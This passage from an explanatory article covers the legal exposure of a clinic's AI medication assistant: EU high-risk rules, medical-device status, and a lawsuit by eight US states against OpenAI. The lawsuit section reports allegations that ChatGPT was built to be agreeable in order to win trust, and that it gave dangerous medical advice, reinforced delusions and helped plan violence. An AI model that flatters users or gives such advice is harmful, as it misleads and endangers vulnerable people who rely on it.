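Having a nurse check the drafts helps the clinic less in Europe than in the United States. Osborne Clarke notes that, for the listed uses, the draft guidelines make human review a requirement for high-risk systems and don't exempt a system from that category for having it. Software that informs a professional's treatment decisions can also count as a medical device.

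### The states' lawsuits against OpenAI

A company can face legal claims over medical advice even if no regulator has classed its product as a medical device. On 14 October 2026, the attorneys general of Arkansas, Arizona, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia sued OpenAI in their state courts. They allege that the company designed ChatGPT to be agreeable to win users' trust, and that the chatbot then gave dangerous medical advice, reinforced delusions and helped people plan violence, according to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026).

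OpenAI replied that it has built "industry-leading age-specific protections" and that "no system can be perfect". It said it would keep adding safeguards and wanted to work with states on rules for the whole industry. The states still have to prove their claims, and they are relying on consumer protection law, so what OpenAI told the public about ChatGPT's safety matters as well as what the chatbot wrote. A clinic that advertises its medication assistant as safe should have test results that support this.
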